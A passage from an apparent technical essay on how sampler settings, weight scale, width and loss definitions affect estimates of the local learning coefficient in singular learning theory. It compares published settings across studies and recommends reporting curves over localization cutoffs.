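Every network within a set uses the same sampler settings, so the settings can't explain the ordering. Minibatch noise is also an unlikely cause, because with these settings and a gradient variance of 1, it adds only about 0.05% to the injected noise. The results therefore support the claim that the same amount of random movement raises the loss less in networks trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum.

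That doesn't yet show that their LLCs are lower, because the size of the weights could produce the same ordering. In its standard form, ResNet18 normalizes the output of each convolution, so doubling a convolution's weights leaves the network's function unchanged. The loss gradient g is then perpendicular to those weights, and a plain training step with learning rate η always makes them longer:

‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²

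Larger learning rates and noisier gradients make the weights grow faster. Doubling the weights divides the curvature by four. In a 3,000-step chain, this would cut the contribution of a direction with curvature 0.4 from about 0.34 to 0.12, although the network and its true LLC would be the same.

Another set of experiments gives some evidence against this explanation. When Lau and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, estimates were also lower with stronger penalties, although smaller weights should have raised the curvature and the estimate. However, the sampler uses the loss without the penalty, and that loss can still have a slope at the trained weights. With the settings used in those experiments, a gradient of length 1 would lower the estimate by about 1,000. Recording the weight sizes and the full-data gradient at each checkpoint would show how much each effect matters.

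Another complication is that the batch-size experiments compare networks after equal numbers of training steps. By step 100,000, a network trained with batches of 16 has seen the dataset 32 times, and one trained with batches of 1,024 has seen it 2,048 times.

Estimates from different sets of experiments are not comparable. The penalty experiments used ε = 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 2,000 steps, which gives a sixth of the running time of the learning-rate experiments. At the end of a chain, a direction of curvature 0.1 contributes about 0.12 in the learning-rate experiments and about 0.02 in the penalty experiments.

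### Published settings in common units

The cutoff from the earlier calculations, γ/(nβ), is the curvature at which a direction contributes half its true value to the estimate. To allow for short chains, the last column of the table shows the larger of γ and 1/(εT), divided by nβ. This rule is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

| Model | nβ | γ | γ/(nβ) | 1/(εT) | Approximate cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
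| One-layer language model (Hoogland and colleagues) | 22 | 300 | 14 | 1.7 | 14 |
| Two-layer language model (Hoogland and colleagues) | 22 | 100 | 4.6 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Regression transformer (Hoogland and colleagues) | 67 | 67 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Modular addition network (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*) | 30 | 5 | 0.17 | 14 | 0.5 |
| ResNet18, 3,000 steps (Lau and colleagues) | 4,600 | 1 | 0.0002 | 1,700 | 0.4 |
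| Regression transformers with varied tasks (Carroll and colleagues) | 30 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Library example (*DevInterp*) | 30 | default | – | 5 | at least 0.2 |
| Digit classifier, 1.9 million parameters (Lau and colleagues) | 5,500 | 100 | 0.02 | 250 | 0.05 |
| Physics-informed network (*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*) | 46 | 1 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
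| Largest deep linear networks (Lau and colleagues) | 72,000 | 1 | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Single attention heads in Pythia-1B (Ji and colleagues) | 1.8 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 250 | 140 |

Across studies, the nominal ratio γ/(nβ) varies by a factor of about a million, and the approximate cutoff by a factor of about 10,000. The nominal ratio can also put studies in the wrong order. It is 5,000 times smaller for ResNet18 than for Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer, but the cutoffs differ by less than a factor of three.

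The physics-informed network has no entry for 1/(εT) because that study used the No-U-Turn Sampler, which works with full gradients and sets path lengths automatically. The DevInterp example uses the default γ, so the table can give only a lower limit for that example's cutoff. The library's documentation warns that all sampling is sensitive to the settings and refers users to a separate tuning guide.

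Two equal cutoffs in this table may not mean the same thing, because curvature depends on the size of the weights and on how the program defines the loss.

### Why equal γ is not equal localization

Suppose two networks compute the same function, but the second network's weights are α times as large. Its weights must then change by α times as much to have the same effect on the function, so its curvatures are smaller by a factor of α². With α = 10, a curvature of 1 becomes 0.01. At nβ = 30 and γ = 1, that direction's contribution to the LLC estimate drops from 0.484 to 0.115, although the two networks have the same LLC. Dividing γ by α² for the second network would make the contributions equal.

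Width has a similar effect. If a layer has d inputs of typical size 1 and each weight moves independently with variance 1/γ, each output of the layer moves with variance d/γ. At γ = 100, an output typically moves by 0.8 with 64 inputs and by 6.4 with 4,096 inputs. This movement stays constant only if γ grows in proportion to width.

A γ taken from smaller models can fit a larger model badly. Ji and colleagues applied settings common for small transformers, with γ = 100, to Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. They tested five components and the full model at four checkpoints, using chains of only 160 steps. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the typical weight ended about three times its usual magnitude from its starting value. No chain stayed in the region where the model's predictions were nearly unchanged, and most estimates were negative.

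Their main sweep used much weaker localization and moved the weights even further. At the final checkpoint, the full model's loss on closing brackets was 1.38 before sampling and averaged 10.56 along the chains. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give 10.83, so the resulting estimate has little to do with the immediate neighbourhood of the trained weights.

Increasing γ didn't solve the problem. Ji and colleagues calculate that holding the weights within about 5% of their typical magnitude would require γ ≈ 700,000. At that strength, the loss gradient hardly affects the chain, and the estimator measures the trace of the Hessian. They therefore drew random perturbations directly, rejected those that changed the predictions too much, and reweighted the rest by their loss.

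### The rescaling experiment

The theoretical LLC doesn't change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates. The rescaling experiment by Lau and colleagues tested whether their estimates share this property. They divided the weights and biases of one layer by α and multiplied the next layer's weights by α. The estimates stayed constant only when they set each layer's step size by hand.

Lau and colleagues set these with a preconditioner, a diagonal matrix that multiplies the update. They calculated its entries from the known value of α and note that a practical method would have to learn them.

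The published formulas need two corrections. Dividing a layer by α multiplies its curvature by α², so its steps should be multiplied by 1/α² and the next layer's by α². The appendix swaps these factors. It also leaves the injected noise unscaled, which would change the distribution being sampled.

Even a correct preconditioner affects only how efficiently the chain reaches its target distribution. If γ is the same for every weight, that target still changes with α. At α = 10,000, a direction of curvature 1 in the second layer has curvature 10⁻⁸ after rescaling, so it would add almost nothing to the estimate from a settled chain with γ = 1. The constant estimates therefore suggest that the pull had almost no influence in this experiment.

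To make the target invariant as well, the pull has to scale with the weights. If A is a diagonal matrix of positive scale factors, the update

w ← w − (ε/2) [ nβ A ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*) ] + N(0, εA)

samples a posterior in which each weight has localization strength γ divided by its entry in A. Setting each entry to the square of the typical weight size in its tensor makes the pull relative, so it holds every weight to the same fraction of its usual magnitude. This is equivalent to the rescaled coordinates that Ji and colleagues use. The estimate then doesn't change when a whole layer is rescaled, and nobody has to know α in advance.

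RMSPropSGLD only partly corrects for differences in curvature between layers. Multiplying a layer's curvature by α² multiplies its gradients by only α, so dividing the steps by the gradient size compensates for just one of the two factors of α. The localization strength also remains the same for every weight.

Lau and colleagues suggest that μ-parameterization might reduce the need to retune for each model size. Greg Yang and colleagues developed this method, which scales initial weights and learning rates with width so that training settings chosen on a small model also work on a large one. It could help with choosing ε, but it was designed for training, where gradient updates move many weights in a coordinated way. SGLD also adds independent noise to every weight, and the effect of that noise grows differently with width. The user would still need a rule for γ.

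### How the loss sets nβ

The value of nβ means little without the definition of the loss. In *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, networks learn to solve a heat equation, and the loss measures how far their output is from satisfying it. The study converts this error into a likelihood by assuming Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ, which the user chooses. With 256 evaluation points and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 46 for any σ, but the weight on the squared error is about 23/σ². Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 therefore has the same effect as raising nβ a hundredfold.

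At σ = 1, the estimates were about 9.5 for every batch size, learning rate and initialization tested, and at σ = 0.1 they were only slightly higher. At σ = 0.01, many were negative, and the study rejected that value.

The estimate's stability between σ = 1 and σ = 0.1 is good evidence that few directions have curvatures between the two cutoffs. Any leftover slope has too small an effect to have hidden an increase. The squared error can't fall below zero, so moving to lower error can reduce the estimate by at most the starting error times its weight. For a solution with the reported error of 1.85 × 10⁻⁵, that limit is 0.04 at σ = 0.1.

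Language models raise the same issue when their tokenizers differ. If one model's tokens average four characters and another's average three, a loss averaged over tokens covers a third more text per token in the first model. Using the same nβ for both therefore weights the first model's loss per character a third more heavily. Multiplying the second model's nβ by 4/3 corrects this.

Comparing the LLCs of models trained on different losses requires a common loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* trains agents with different discount factors, which control how much future rewards count, and estimates all their LLCs with one fixed loss. This is valid in that setting because the same weights minimize the loss for every discount factor between 0 and 1. In general, a model at a minimum of its own training loss may not be at a minimum of the common loss.

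### Shared settings, matched ratios or a curve

Using the same raw settings for every model is reasonable when the models share an architecture, data and loss, and their weights are similar in size. Carroll and colleagues' models nearly met these conditions, although their tasks differed. If models differ in weight size or layer width, the same γ localizes each one differently.

Matching γ/(nβ) makes two quadratic landscapes comparable if their curvatures are in the same units. Quartic directions need matching γ/√(nβ) instead. Keeping both nβ and the relative localization fixed avoids choosing between the two rules, so it is the better default for models of different sizes.

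But the choice to make localization relative affects the results. Ji and colleagues ranked 144 components of Pythia-1B by their estimated coefficients and compared the ranking with how much the model's predictions changed when they removed each component's output. With relative localization, the rank correlation was 0.64 on synthetic bracket strings and 0.16 on brackets in natural text. With the same absolute localization for every weight, it was 0.86 and 0.56. The test with absolute localization also used a different overall radius, so the switch from relative to absolute may not explain the whole difference.

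The most informative option is to report how the estimate changes with the cutoff. Suppose model C has 100 directions of curvature 10, and model D has 400 directions of curvature 0.01. Their estimates from settled chains would be:

| γ/(nβ) | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 49.5 | 18.2 |
| 0.01 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.001 | 50.0 | 181.8 |
| True value | 50 | 200 |

A researcher using the ratio of 1 from Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer would conclude that model C is far more complex, while one using a ratio of 0.001 would conclude the opposite, even if both sampled their targets perfectly. If one model's curve is higher at every cutoff, the user can rank the models with some confidence over that range, but if the curves cross, no single setting gives a fair ranking.

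Real models can be strongly sensitive to this choice. Ji and colleagues calculated the full distribution of curvatures for each component and found no gap. At low cutoffs, the quadratic part of the estimate grew roughly as the inverse cutoff to the power 0.6, so making the cutoff ten times smaller quadrupled it. However, doubling or halving the localization radius or nβ left the ranking of 18 test components almost unchanged, with rank correlations of at least 0.975.

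Large changes in the cutoff altered what the estimate measured. At high cutoffs, the estimate is proportional to the trace. For the components that match brackets, changes in the trace during training had a correlation of 0.56 with changes in causal importance. At a very low cutoff, where the estimate counts constrained directions, the correlation was 0.09. Ji and colleagues conclude that these components became more important by acting more strongly along directions that were already constrained.

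A sampled curve needn't take much compute. Three values of γ and three of nβ, each spaced by factors of ten, require nine estimates but give only five distinct ratios. Settings that share a ratio also provide the test described earlier, because their estimates should agree if the quadratic formula holds. For small components, a user can compute the curvatures directly to get the quadratic part of the whole curve without running SGLD, but this misses the higher-order degeneracy that the LLC is meant to capture.

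### When the architectures differ

Even exact coefficients would not always show which of two models computes the simpler function. Lau and colleagues give an example with one weight w between 0 and 1, in which the model outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x). The function f₁ is simple, such as the identity, and f₂ is complicated, such as a random lookup table. At w = 1 the model computes f₁. Near this point, the output changes in proportion to the change in w, so the squared error is quadratic and λ = 1/2. At w = 0 the model computes f₂. Near this point, the output changes only as w⁸ and the squared error as w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. The simpler function has the higher coefficient because w must be set more precisely to represent it.

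The LLC therefore measures how tightly a solution constrains a particular model's weights. Carroll and colleagues give a related reason why they could estimate the LLC only for their trained transformers and not for the ideal algorithms those transformers approximate. A difference in LLC between two architectures may be real without implying that one network has learned a more complicated function.

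### What a comparison should report

The Bayesian influence function averages over the same localized posterior, and the 2025 paper on it acknowledges that the choice of β and γ lacks a rigorous basis. Hitchcock and colleagues leave studying the robustness of their selection procedure to future work. Until there is a theoretical rule for choosing these settings, readers need enough detail to judge how much a comparison depends on them.

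*Dead-Direction Signatures* has one of the more explicit procedures for choosing settings. For each task, it tries a five-by-five grid of ε and γ and accepts a setting only if R̂ is at most 1.10 and each chain has an effective sample size of at least 25. It then checks the chosen setting with a run about nine times as long. It flags calibrations that fail and bases no claims on them. The longer run is the most useful check, because chains that start from the same point can pass the other two before they have settled.

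The final selection step, which picks the accepted setting whose estimates vary least relative to their mean, is less convincing. Like choosing the clearest plateau, it tends to favour a large γ unless minibatch noise dominates. Fixing γ across tasks first and using the grid only to choose ε would avoid this.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* lists ε, γ and the number of steps in its settings table but not nβ, so a reader can't calculate the cutoff from the table. A comparison should give nβ, the exact update rule, the burn-in, the batch size, how the loss is averaged, and the number of failed chains for each model. It should also give the typical weight size in each layer, so readers can convert γ into a relative distance, and the length of the full-data gradient at w*, so they can check whether a remaining slope could have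 changed the ranking. Both take little computing time to measure.
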